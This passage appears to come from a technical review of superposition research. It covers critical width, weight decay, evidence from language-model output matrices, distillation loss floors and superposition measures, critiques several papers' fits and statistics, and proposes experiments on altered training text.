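When firing probabilities follow a power law, the networks store the most frequent features first. Dropping a rare feature adds little to the loss, while storing it requires an especially strong bias, because the feature is absent on nearly every input. Representing every feature therefore takes more width than if all were equally frequent. The loss still falls, because the networks give frequent features more room, which reduces their crosstalk.

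Guo and colleagues also varied how much the number of active features differs between inputs, keeping the average at 20. More variation raised the critical width. Correlated features in text should have a similar effect, since they give some tokens many more active features than others. This can't hold for arbitrarily strong correlation, because if a group of features always fired together, a single direction could indicate whether the group is active. The experiments treat all features alike, so they do not include the clusters of related words that Prieto and colleagues found.

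The boundary between partial and full representation is clear only for frequency exponents up to about 1. At an exponent of 2, the lengths of the directions decrease smoothly from frequent to rare features, with no gap between stored and dropped ones. The exponents fitted to SAE latents are close to where the boundary starts to blur. A language model may therefore store features less and less well the rarer they are, without a sharp critical width.

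### On which side is Gemma-2-2B?

The table shows the critical width for several values of the mean active count and the number of features, assuming equal firing probabilities and a constant of 1.

| Mean active count | 10,000 features | 10 million features | 1 billion features |
|---|---|---|---|
| 25 | 150 | 320 | 440 |
| 100 | 460 | 1,150 | 1,610 |
| 200 | 780 | 2,160 | 3,090 |
| 500 | 1,500 | 4,950 | 7,250 |

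If there are 10 million features, Gemma-2-2B's width of 2,304 is twice the critical width when an average of 100 features are active, and less than half the critical width when 500 are. The two widths are equal at about 214 active features. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso's method of choosing L0 by the overlap between latents suggests an average of 200 to 300, so the model's width could be above or below the critical width.

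The unknown constant matters as much as Ē. With a constant of 1 and 10 million features, the model reaches its critical width at 214 active features. Doubling the constant lowers that count to about 100, and halving it raises the count to about 460. The total number of features matters much less because it appears only in the logarithm. Raising it from 10 million to 1 billion lowers the count from 214 to 146.

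Estimates of Ē and n from SAE latents also miss any features that the language model drops, so the critical width looks smaller than it is. The error in Ē should be small if the dropped features are mostly rare.

A model below its critical width would still be in superposition. In the simplified theory, a network of width m below its critical width m* represents about m/m* of its features. With 10 million equally frequent features and 500 active at once, Gemma-2-2B would represent about 47% of them, or roughly 2,000 per dimension. The measurements don't establish whether the model drops a large share of its features, but in this example it would store far more features than it has dimensions either way.

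### Weight decay

The regime can depend on the training method as well as on data statistics and width. Liu and colleagues kept the data the same and varied the strength of weight decay, the penalty on large weights. They also used negative values, which pull the length of each feature's vector towards 1.

With enough positive weight decay, the networks ended in weak superposition, storing about as many features as they had dimensions. With negative weight decay, they stored nearly all features. Weight decay had this effect for frequency exponents from 0 to 2 and at every width tested. At the same width, networks in stronger superposition had lower loss, so positive weight decay kept networks from reaching a better solution.

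The critical-width formula also suggests that these networks would have stored nearly all features without weight decay, and that the weak regime in these experiments was mostly a product of training. For 1,000 features with one active on average, the formula gives a critical width of about 7, and even the narrowest network had 10 dimensions. This is only a rough check, because the formula applies when more features are active and all features are equally frequent.

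Language models trained on the same text could therefore be in different regimes. The strength of weight decay in a language model can't be compared directly with its strength in the toy model, because its effect depends on how strongly the loss gradient opposes it and on the data. In Prieto and colleagues' networks, weight decay encouraged overlapping representations of related words instead of making the network drop those words.

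Liu and colleagues propose that language models might train more efficiently if training encouraged superposition. They point to nGPT as a possible example. This architecture keeps activations and rows of its weight matrices at a fixed length, and it trains faster than usual. But nGPT changes many things at once, so its speed is weak evidence about superposition.

The length of a feature's direction is also an unreliable sign of how frequent the feature is. In Liu and colleagues' networks, more frequent features tended to have longer directions. Guo and colleagues trained their networks without weight decay, and among the features those networks stored, the more frequent ones had slightly shorter directions because they needed less compensation for the bias.

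### Evidence from four families of language models

Liu and colleagues also looked for signs of strong superposition in real models. They used the OPT, GPT-2, Qwen2.5 and Pythia model families, with sizes from about 70 million to 72 billion parameters. They treated each vocabulary token as a feature, so the number of features equals the vocabulary size. They took each feature's direction from the output matrix, which converts the final activation into a score for each possible next token.

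They made four measurements:

- In samples of a million tokens, token frequency fell with rank with an exponent close to 1 for all four tokenizers and all four text collections they tried.
- No token's row in the output matrix had a length near zero. Since there are many more tokens than dimensions, Liu and colleagues conclude that the models are in strong superposition.
- The mean squared overlap between the rows, after scaling them to length 1, was roughly 1/m. The values were too noisy for Liu and colleagues to fit an exponent.
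- The loss on the four text collections fell with width with an exponent of 0.91 ± 0.04.

To get this last number, they fitted

L = C / m^a + L₀

The fit uses the same C and a for all models, and a separate constant L₀ for each combination of model family and text collection. L₀ represents the loss that would remain at infinite width, such as loss due to the unpredictability of the text. The fit has 18 parameters, 16 of which are values of L₀.

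For a second estimate, they used the scaling law for Chinchilla, a series of models from DeepMind. In that law, the part of the loss that depends on model size is inversely proportional to the number of parameters to the power 0.35. The number of parameters in these models grows as the width to the power 2.52, so this part of the loss is inversely proportional to the width to the power 0.88 ± 0.06.

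Both estimates are much closer to 1 than to the values near 0 that weak superposition predicts for a frequency exponent of 1. This is encouraging for the theory because the toy model wasn't adjusted to fit these losses. But each step from the toy model to the language models has problems.

### Tokens as features

Liu and colleagues did not measure superposition in the layers before the output matrix, which represent many properties of text besides individual tokens.

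Choosing tokens as the features also makes strong superposition almost inevitable. Ē is then 1, and for a vocabulary of 50,000 the critical-width formula gives about 11 dimensions. The formula isn't accurate for such a small Ē, but all of these models have hundreds or thousands of dimensions. A language model could be more than wide enough for its vocabulary but too narrow to store all the features in its middle layers, where hundreds may be active at once.

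### Overlaps that random directions would also have

Random directions have an average squared overlap of 1/m, so finding that value in a trained model does not show that training arranged the tokens to reduce interference. For 50,000 directions in 768 dimensions, roughly the size of the smallest GPT-2's output matrix, the lowest possible mean squared overlap is 0.00128 and the expected value for random directions is 0.00130. A randomly initialized output matrix would pass both this test and the test that no row has a length near zero.

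The result does rule out some alternatives. For example, if most tokens clustered around a few directions, the average would be much higher than 1/m.

Liu and colleagues compare trained and random directions in their toy models using the variance of the overlaps' absolute values, which is zero if all overlaps are equally large and about 0.36/m for random directions. Unless the frequencies were very uneven, the frequent features in the toy models had a lower variance than random directions, so training had spread them out more evenly. They calculated the same variance for the language models, but only as a step towards the mean squared overlap. Comparing this variance with 0.36/m would be an easy additional test, although correlated words could raise it even in a well-trained model.

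### Softmax instead of ReLU

The toy network can drop a rare feature by giving its direction a length of zero, because the output for that feature is then constant and close to correct on most inputs. A language model can't drop a rare token this way. The softmax function turns the scores of all tokens into probabilities, and a row of length zero always gives a score of zero, which isn't necessarily a low score. To make a rare token improbable, the model needs a row for it that points away from the usual activations. Rare tokens therefore need non-zero rows even if the model has learned little about when they occur, so row lengths are weak evidence of whether the model is in the toy model's strong regime.

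Liu and colleagues themselves suggest that softmax may be the reason language models reach strong superposition without negative weight decay. They also argue that it does not change how the loss depends on width. Suppose the final activation has length 1 and points exactly along the row of the correct token i. For small overlaps, the part of the cross-entropy loss that depends on model size is then approximately

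½ exp(−‖Wᵢ‖) Σⱼ≠ᵢ (Wᵢ·Wⱼ / ‖Wᵢ‖)²

The squared overlaps fall as 1/m, so this part of the loss also falls as 1/m if the row lengths don't depend on width. Liu and colleagues found that the row lengths vary little with model size.

The approximation also contains the plain sum of the overlaps, which Liu and colleagues expect to depend only on correlations in the text. This step is less secure, because the overlaps between related words, such as the months, changed considerably with width in the word networks of Prieto and colleagues. The assumption that the activation points exactly at one token also leaves out the common case where several continuations are plausible.

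### Width, depth and the remaining loss

Wider models in these families are usually also deeper, so a fit of loss against width also captures the benefit of more layers. To account for this, Liu and colleagues split the size-dependent loss into a width part and a depth part that add together. For a given number of parameters, an efficient design balances the two, so they expect both parts to shrink at a similar rate as models grow. If the width part falls as 1/m, the total should too. The measured exponent is then compatible with their theory, but the argument relies on the 1/m law that the measurement was supposed to test.

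An exponent near 1 also has a simpler explanation. If the loss for a given number of parameters hardly depends on a model's shape, as Kaplan and colleagues found, the exponent in width depends on how designers scale depth. The number of parameters grows roughly as the square of the width at constant depth, and as its cube if depth grows in proportion to width. Chinchilla's exponent of 0.35 then gives an exponent in width of 0.70 in the first case and 1.05 in the second. The measured values lie between these two, as expected when depth grows more slowly than width.

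Training models of different widths with the same depth could help decide between these explanations. If overlap between features limits the loss, the part of the loss that depends on width should still fall with an exponent near 1. If only the number of parameters matters, the exponent should be closer to 0.70. The range of widths would have to be large, because the constant L₀ can absorb much of the difference.

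Another fit shows how much this constant matters. Michaud and colleagues' exponent of 0.083 in parameters for Pythia models corresponds to only about 0.21 in width, since parameters grow roughly as the width to the power 2.5 in these families. Weak superposition predicts a similar value for features with a frequency exponent of 1.2, and Liu and colleagues point out that the quantization model behaves like their weak regime. The two fits use different texts and ranges of model sizes, but they may differ mainly in how much of the loss is assumed to be irreducible. The exponent alone is therefore weak evidence for either regime.

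In their September 2026 survey, Shi and colleagues accept that the fits support an empirical connection between superposition and scaling, but consider its mechanism still unproven because the analysis covers only the output matrix and treats tokens as features. They suggest testing whether interference predicts how the loss changes when the width or the feature statistics change. Apart from an experiment that distilled a language model into narrower ones, the evidence so far is mostly comparisons of exponents.

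### Do language models contain polytopes?

Shi and colleagues also review the geometric arrangements that researchers have observed. Their examples of polytopes all come from toy models. They report curved surfaces and concepts that take up several dimensions in language models, but no polytopes. This is only weak evidence that language models lack polytopes, because the survey does not describe a systematic search for them.

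The large-width theory gives a better reason not to expect polytopes. They appear in toy models when both the number of active features and the number of dimensions are small. In the wide networks of Guo and colleagues, each feature overlaps slightly with very many others. Forcing all directions to have the same length brought the mean squared overlap to its theoretical minimum and hardly changed the loss above the critical width. Even then, the crosstalk looked much like that of random directions, especially when features far outnumbered dimensions.

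Real models would differ from the toy models in feature dimensionality, the share of a dimension that each feature has to itself. If 10 million features shared 2,304 dimensions evenly, each would have about 0.0002 of a dimension. Even the roughly 8,500 stable latents in Gerasimov and colleagues' GPT-2 dictionary would have only about 0.09 each, well below the smallest toy value of 3/8. Small polytopes could still exist in parts of the activation space that only a few features occupy.

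Opposite pairs of dense latents and the circle of months probably have causes other than interference minimisation, though they look like polytopes. The pairs seem to represent signed quantities, and minimising interference between independent features would not explain why January is next to February.

To search for polytopes, researchers would need the directions of nearly all features in some part of the activation space. They could then check whether the feature dimensionalities cluster at the toy model's fractions, and whether the same clusters appear in SAEs trained from different random starting weights. Missing latents would make the dimensionalities too high, and absorption can make orthogonal features appear to overlap. Even a clear cluster at 1/2 would therefore need a comparison with synthetic data.

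## Have toy predictions been tested with measured parameters?

Matching a scaling exponent is weak evidence, because several theories predict similar exponents. A stronger test would measure feature frequencies and importances in a trained language model and then use them to predict something else about the model. *Geometric Limits of Knowledge Distillation* (Sarkar and Deka, 2026) comes closest to such a test.

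Knowledge distillation trains a small model, the student, to reproduce the output probabilities of a larger one, the teacher. Small students stop improving at a loss above zero, which Sarkar and Deka call the loss floor. They argue that a narrow student doesn't have room for all the teacher's features, and that the floor is the combined importance of the features the student drops.

### A formula for the loss floor

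Sarkar and Deka take the number of features that fit in a layer from compressed sensing. If every feature fires with probability p, a student of width m has room for

k = m / (p ln(1/p))

features. They assume that the student stores the k most important features and loses the rest completely. The floor is then

L = Σᵢ>ₖ Iᵢ E[xᵢ²]

where Iᵢ is a feature's importance and E[xᵢ²] is its mean squared value. The floor reaches zero at a width of Ē ln(n/Ē), which is the critical width of Guo and colleagues with a constant of 1.

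The capacity formula is meant for sparse features and breaks down for dense ones. Toy networks give each dense feature its own dimension, but the formula never allows fewer than 2.7 features per dimension, and the number it allows grows without limit as p approaches 1. This hardly matters for language models, where p is small, but some of the toy tests use a p of 0.2.

### The test on toy networks

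Sarkar and Deka first tested the formula on the 2022 network, where they could set every parameter. They tested 48 configurations, combining three feature counts (10, 20 and 40), four teacher widths (3, 5, 8 and 10) and four sparsity levels (80%, 90%, 95% and 99%). In each configuration, they trained students of every width from 1 up to the teacher's, with 20 random seeds per width. The importance of feature i was proportional to 1/i.

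Across 140 data points, the predicted and actual floors had a Pearson correlation of 0.93, but the predictions had a mean absolute percentage error of 93.9%. Correlation can be high despite large errors because it ignores scale. If every prediction were exactly twice the actual floor, the correlation would be 1 and the error 100%. Correlation also depends mostly on the largest floors, while small floors can produce very large percentage errors.

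The correlation shows that the floor changes with width, sparsity and the number of features roughly as the formula predicts. This is a modest success, because almost any theory would predict a higher loss for narrower students and for features that fire more often. Sarkar and Deka contrast the correlation with an R² of −0.04 for a formula that allows only one feature per dimension. But R², unlike correlation, penalises errors of scale, so the comparison doesn't show that the simpler formula correlates any worse.

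The percentage error shows that the formula can't predict the floor's height even when all parameters are known exactly, so bad measurements can't be the reason. Oddly, though, the paper's abstract reports a median accuracy above 93% at every sparsity level. A few tiny floors with enormous percentage errors could reconcile the two figures, or 93.9% may be an accuracy mislabeled as an error. Sarkar and Deka's remark that the formula systematically overestimates the floors fits a large error better than a mislabeled accuracy.

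That remark also conflicts with their theorem, which presents the formula as a lower bound on any student's loss. If trained students do beat it, the formula must underestimate how much they can store or overestimate the loss from dropping a feature. It does overestimate that loss somewhat, because it doesn't account for the bias filling in a dropped feature's mean. For feature values spread evenly between 0 and 1, this explains an overestimate of at most 18% when p is 0.2, and less for rarer features.

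The 140 points appear to be the cases with a predicted floor above zero, out of 312 combinations of configuration and student width. At 99% sparsity, where Sarkar and Deka report the best accuracy, only 4 of 78 predictions are above zero. The formula allows 21 features in a single dimension at this sparsity, although any two directions in one dimension are either the same or opposite. The actual loss is close to zero mainly because features that fire on 1% of inputs add little to it even when the network drops them.

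### Measuring the teacher

The teacher in the main experiment is Pythia-410M, an open language model with 24 layers and a width of 1,024. Sarkar and Deka trained SAEs with 32,768 latents and an L1 penalty on layers 8, 12 and 16, using 300 million tokens. They counted a latent as a feature if it fired on more than one token in 100,000, and measured its importance as the mean square of its value.

Layer 12 had 28,665 live latents, of which 218 fired on an average token. This gives a mean firing probability of 0.76%, room for 27 features per dimension and a critical width of 1,065. The critical widths for layers 8 and 16 are 1,147 and 1,186.

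Sarkar and Deka take this agreement as a sign that the result does not depend on the layer, but it may instead reflect how the SAEs were set up. The number of live latents is close to the chosen dictionary size in all three layers, and the chosen sparsity penalty largely determines L0. With the same number of live latents, an L0 of 100 would give a critical width of about 570, and an L0 of 400 would give about 1,700. For layer 8, the calculation uses an L0 of 235, but the paper's text gives about 7,400, which would raise the critical width to about 10,600.

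All three estimates exceed the teacher's width, which Sarkar and Deka say confirms that the teacher is in superposition. But a model below its critical width could not store all its features. The formula implies that the teacher can store about 25,200 features in layer 16, while the SAE extracted 29,169 from that layer's activations. Either some latents are not separate features or the formula underestimates capacity.

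The importances are also questionable, because a latent's contribution to the activations only weakly predicts its effect on the output. And the formula uses one average firing probability for all latents, even though they fire at different rates.

### Predicted and observed floors

Sarkar and Deka distilled the teacher into five students, all with 24 layers, for 30,000 training steps. The table shows the final losses and the predictions based on layer 12. The last column gives those predictions after Sarkar and Deka rescaled them to fit the losses.

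| Student width | Features that fit | Predicted floor | Observed loss (nats per token) | Rescaled prediction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 128 | 3,446 | 0.0795 | 1.320 | 1.336 |
| 256 | 6,892 | 0.0400 | 1.008 | 0.982 |
| 512 | 13,784 | 0.0111 | 0.733 | 0.723 |
| 768 | 20,676 | 0.0016 | 0.652 | 0.637 |
| 1,024 | 27,568 | 0.0001 | 0.586 | 0.624 |

The predicted floors are in units of squared activation, so they need a conversion factor before anyone can compare them with a loss in nats. Sarkar and Deka fitted

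observed loss = C × predicted floor + B

and obtained C = 8.97, B = 0.623 and an R² of 0.993. Both constants therefore come from the losses that the formula was supposed to predict. Sarkar and Deka argue that B is not really fitted, because the widest student gives an independent value of 0.586. Using that value would leave one free constant, but it also uses up one of the five observations. For C, they offer only a rough estimate of 13.5, which is 50% too high.

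Fitting two constants to five points is a weak test of the theory. A straight line in 1/m, which needs no SAE, fits the same losses with an R² of 0.98. The formula also has the wrong shape at larger widths. With B at 0.586, it predicts a loss 0.014 nats above the baseline for the student of width 768, but the measured loss is 0.066 nats above it.

Sarkar and Deka also fitted a power law with three constants, 11.6 × m^−0.47 + 0.13, which has an R² of 0.998. Its predicted loss approaches 0.13 as width increases, far below the supposed baseline of about 0.6. A student of width 2,048 would help decide between the two fits, because the power law predicts a loss of about 0.45 for it, while the two-part formula predicts no further improvement. It would also test the critical width of 1,065, which no student in the experiment exceeded.

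Without any fitting, the measured parameters predicted only the order of the floors, with narrower students doing worse. That order was correct, but a theory based only on parameter count would predict it too.

The baseline is the weakest part of the argument. Sarkar and Deka call it architectural, but the student of width 1,024 has the same architecture as the teacher and would have zero loss with the teacher's weights. Its loss of 0.586 must therefore come from training, which covered about 490 million tokens, or 1.2 per parameter. Training the narrowest student for another 10,000 steps lowered its loss by 2.8%, so even that student had not quite reached its floor. If wider students would gain more from longer training, the true floors fall faster with width than the floors in the table.

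Sarkar and Deka also tested whether students lose features, using linear probes for six properties of a text, such as whether it is in French or about sports. The probes were nearly as accurate on the student of width 128 as on the teacher, with an average change of about 1.3 percentage points. They conclude that the student loses thousands of fine-grained features but keeps broad concepts. The result is consistent with that, but also with the student having lost no features. They acknowledge that checking individual latents would be a sharper test. The formula predicts which 3,446 of the layer-12 latents survive at a width of 128, so probes for latents ranked just above and just below that cutoff should give very different results.

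### Measuring superposition without a list of features

Other predictions concern only the direction of a change, for example that some kind of training will reduce superposition. To test these, researchers need a measure of superposition but not every feature's frequency and importance. Bereska, Tzifa-Kratira and colleagues (2025), in *Superposition as Lossy Compression*, propose one that is based on SAE latents. They add up each latent's values over many inputs and divide by the total for all latents, which gives the latent's share qᵢ. The effective number of features is

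F = exp(−Σᵢ qᵢ ln qᵢ)

and the measure of superposition is F divided by the number of neurons. Four latents with equal shares count as four effective features. If one has a share of 0.7 and the others have 0.1 each, F is only 2.6.

Bereska and colleagues interpret F as the smallest number of neurons that could carry the same features without interference, but F can be smaller than that number when features can be active together. For example, if one feature has a share of 90% and 99 others divide the rest equally, F is about 2.2, but storing all 100 features without overlap takes 100 dimensions. A low F therefore doesn't rule out superposition in the sense of more features than dimensions, especially if most features are rare.

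To check the measure, Bereska and colleagues trained 100 toy networks with 20 features in 5 dimensions, at sparsities from 0.1% to 99.9%, and then trained an SAE with 40 latents on each. The values computed from the SAEs correlated at 0.94 with those computed directly from the toy networks' weights. As with the loss floors, a high correlation doesn't show that the absolute numbers are right. In another test, the effective number of features kept growing with the size of the dictionary when the sparsity penalty was weak, but levelled off when the penalty was stronger. They therefore recommend comparing networks only under identical SAE settings.

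One result from Bereska and colleagues fits the toy models well. When they reduced the width of small transformers that reverse or sort a short sequence, the number of effective features per neuron rose to about one and then stopped rising, and the networks began to fail instead of going into superposition. They attribute this to features being active on most inputs, a case in which the toy models predict no superposition. However, they had expected these networks to show a range of superposition levels, and they offered this explanation after seeing the result. Measuring the features' firing probabilities would test it properly.

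Bereska and colleagues also tested a prediction by Elhage and colleagues about adversarial examples, which are inputs with small changes designed to make a network fail. If these changes work by exploiting interference, then training a network to withstand them (adversarial training) should reduce superposition. The tests used image classifiers of several sizes and adversarial changes of different strengths.

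The effective number of features rose to as much as twice its original value when there were two classes to distinguish, and fell by up to 60% when there were ten. Networks with very few neurons lost features however many classes there were, while wide ones gained them even with ten. In ResNet-18, a deeper image classifier, early layers lost up to half of their effective features, and late layers ended up with as many as four times their original number.

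This contradicts the claim that adversarial training always reduces superposition. It is weaker evidence against the toy models themselves, because adversarial training also changes the task. A network may need additional features to resist attacks, and the toy models don't predict how many. It can add them if it has spare capacity, but otherwise it may have to drop others. These experiments also provide little evidence about language models, because Bereska and colleagues measured only one trained language model, Pythia-70M, and did not train it adversarially.

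### When a prediction fails

Even with accurately measured parameters, a failed prediction could mean that the toy theory is wrong about the best arrangement of features, or that training did not reach that arrangement.

Chen, Lau and colleagues (2023) show in *Dynamical versus Bayesian Phase Transitions in a Toy Model of Superposition* that training can easily miss the best arrangement. They studied the 2022 network with six equally important features, two dimensions and exactly one active feature per input. They proved that several regular polygons are critical points of the loss, where the gradient is zero and training can stall. The hexagon, which stores all six features, has a loss of 0.048. The pentagon, which drops one feature, has a loss of 0.069, or 0.062 if the bias fills in the dropped feature's mean.

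In experiments by Chen, Lau and colleagues, training moved from one polygon to another in sudden steps separated by long plateaus. It went from versions of the square to the pentagon, then to the pentagon with the better bias, but they never saw it move from a pentagon to the hexagon. A researcher who correctly calculated that storing all six features gives the lowest loss would have found a network that stored only five. The team notes that the move to the hexagon may be possible but very unlikely at any given moment of training.

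They also found that the favoured arrangement depends on the amount of data. They sampled from the Bayesian posterior instead of training one network. The posterior weights every possible setting of the network by how well it explains the data and by a prior, and sampling from it does not get stuck the way training does. The pentagon was more probable for small data sets, and the hexagon became more probable at 600 to 700 examples, or about 100 occurrences of each feature. The hexagon fits better but requires more precisely tuned weights, so it becomes more probable only with enough data. Rare features occur few times in a language model's training data, so the arrangement that is optimal for unlimited text may not be the one to expect.

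Neubauer and Assis, in *toy models of superposition 2*, repeated these experiments with less sparse data. They used ten sparsity levels, down to 43%. At each level, they trained 200 networks starting from a noisy square and 200 starting from the hexagon that is optimal for very sparse data. Their features are either 0 or 1, and this hexagon reconstructs single features perfectly when its vectors have a length of √2 and the bias is −1. The active feature gets an output of 2 − 1 = 1, and its neighbours get 1 − 1 = 0.

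The hexagon remained the best solution down to a sparsity of 96.4%, but networks that started from a square seldom found it. Many ended with at least one feature that stopped receiving updates because its weights were near zero and its bias was strongly negative. At lower sparsities the best solutions were pentagons and squares, and the networks tended to stay in the square they started from. A few additional runs suggested that a larger step size would have produced more hexagons, so what a network stores can depend on a setting that the theory does not include.

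In a toy network, researchers can test whether the theory is wrong about the optimum or training failed to reach it by starting training at the predicted solution. If the network stays there and has a lower loss than networks trained from random weights, the theory was right about the optimum. Nobody knows how to write down the predicted solution for a language model. Distillation is a partial substitute because a student as wide as its teacher has at least one known perfect solution, so any loss above zero is a failure of training. For ordinary language models, researchers could train the same model with several seeds and step sizes. If the same features were missing every time, bad luck in training would be a less likely explanation, although the same obstacle could affect every run.

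### Changing the training text

Existing language models are also limited as test cases because their features differ in frequency, importance and correlation all at once. This makes it hard to tell which of these causes a difference in how a model stores features. Researchers could avoid this by training language models on text in which they vary the frequency of one concept and keep everything else the same.

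Researchers could, for example, invent several towns, write similar sentences about each, and insert them into the training text at rates from one in ten thousand tokens to one in ten million. They would then know the firing probabilities without using an SAE. After training models of several widths, they could use probes to check which towns each model represents and how much the towns' directions overlap with other features' directions. The toy models predict that the rarest towns will be dropped first as width decreases.

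A model might also fail to represent a rare town because it has seen too few examples. To rule this out, the researchers could keep the number of sentences about the town fixed and change the firing probability by varying the amount of other text. They could also train a wider model on the same text. If it learned the town and the narrow model did not, there were enough examples and width was probably the limit.

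The researchers could vary correlation in the same way, by keeping two towns equally frequent and changing how often they appear in the same passage. They could vary importance by changing how much knowing the town helps to predict the words that follow.

No one seems to have published this experiment for a language model and used it to test the toy models' predictions. Some studies use natural differences in frequency instead. *On Linear Representations and Pretraining Data Frequency in Language Models* (Merullo, 2025) examined factual relations, such as that between countries and their capitals. Models were more likely to represent a relation linearly if its subjects and objects often occurred together in the training text. The link was strong enough to estimate how often a term occurred in the training text from a model's representations, even for a different model trained on different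 text. This agrees with the toy models' prediction that frequent features get better representations, but frequent facts may also differ from rare ones in other ways.

*Predictable Confabulations* (2026) proposes that a language model recalls a fact if the fact's signal is larger than the interference. The signal grows as a power of the fact's frequency in the training text, and interference shrinks as 1/√N, where N is the effective number of dimensions. Larger models should therefore recall rarer facts. The paper's data on model size and topic frequency are consistent with the predicted curve, but the paper states that they don't rule out other curves.

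The closest study to the missing experiment changes correlation and not frequency. Karkada, Korchinski and colleagues (2026), in *Symmetry in language statistics shapes the geometry of model representations*, analysed word-embedding models, which learn a vector for each word from how often pairs of words occur near each other. These models approximately factorise a matrix with the entries

log(Pᵢⱼ / (PᵢPⱼ))

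where Pᵢⱼ is the probability that words i and j occur together and Pᵢ and Pⱼ are their separate probabilities. A model of width m keeps the m strongest patterns in this matrix, much as principal component analysis would.

If the chance that two months occur together in text depends only on the time between them, the patterns for the months are sine and cosine waves over the year. The slowest pair of waves places the months on a circle, and faster waves add smaller ripples. Karkada and colleagues confirmed that co-occurrence in real text has roughly this form, and their predicted curves closely match both word embeddings trained on Wikipedia and the internal representations of a large language model. In this case, text statistics predict the geometry of a trained model. But the theory covers only correlations and doesn't predict which features a model drops or when features begin to share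 dimensions.

They then removed all sentences in which two months occur together. The circle remained in embeddings of moderate width. They attribute this to the many other words that also depend on the time of year, so that the words appearing near each month still follow a seasonal pattern. An experiment that only shuffled which months occur together could therefore leave the circle intact even if correlation causes it. To remove the correlation, researchers would also have to break the link between the months and words such as "snow" or "harvest". This is easier with invented concepts, which have no established associations with other words.

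Models trained on altered text could also test a prediction about the speed of learning. In *Superposition unifies power-law training dynamics*, Chen, Chen and colleagues (2026) trained toy networks on 1,024 features whose frequencies fall as a power of their rank. Without superposition, the networks learn features in order of frequency, and the loss falls slowly. If all features have equal weight in the target and the frequency exponent is 1.1, the loss falls only as t^−0.09, where t is training time. When the features must pass through a narrower layer with fixed random directions, the network learns them all in parallel. The loss then falls roughly as 1/t in the middle of training for every frequency curve they tested.

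These experiments used only toy networks, and the theory does not yet explain why the exponent is close to 1. Researchers could test the prediction on language models by resampling the training documents to make the distribution of topic frequencies steeper or flatter, then comparing the loss curves. If superposition has the same effect in language models, the part of the loss that still depends on training time should fall at a similar rate for all versions of the text.
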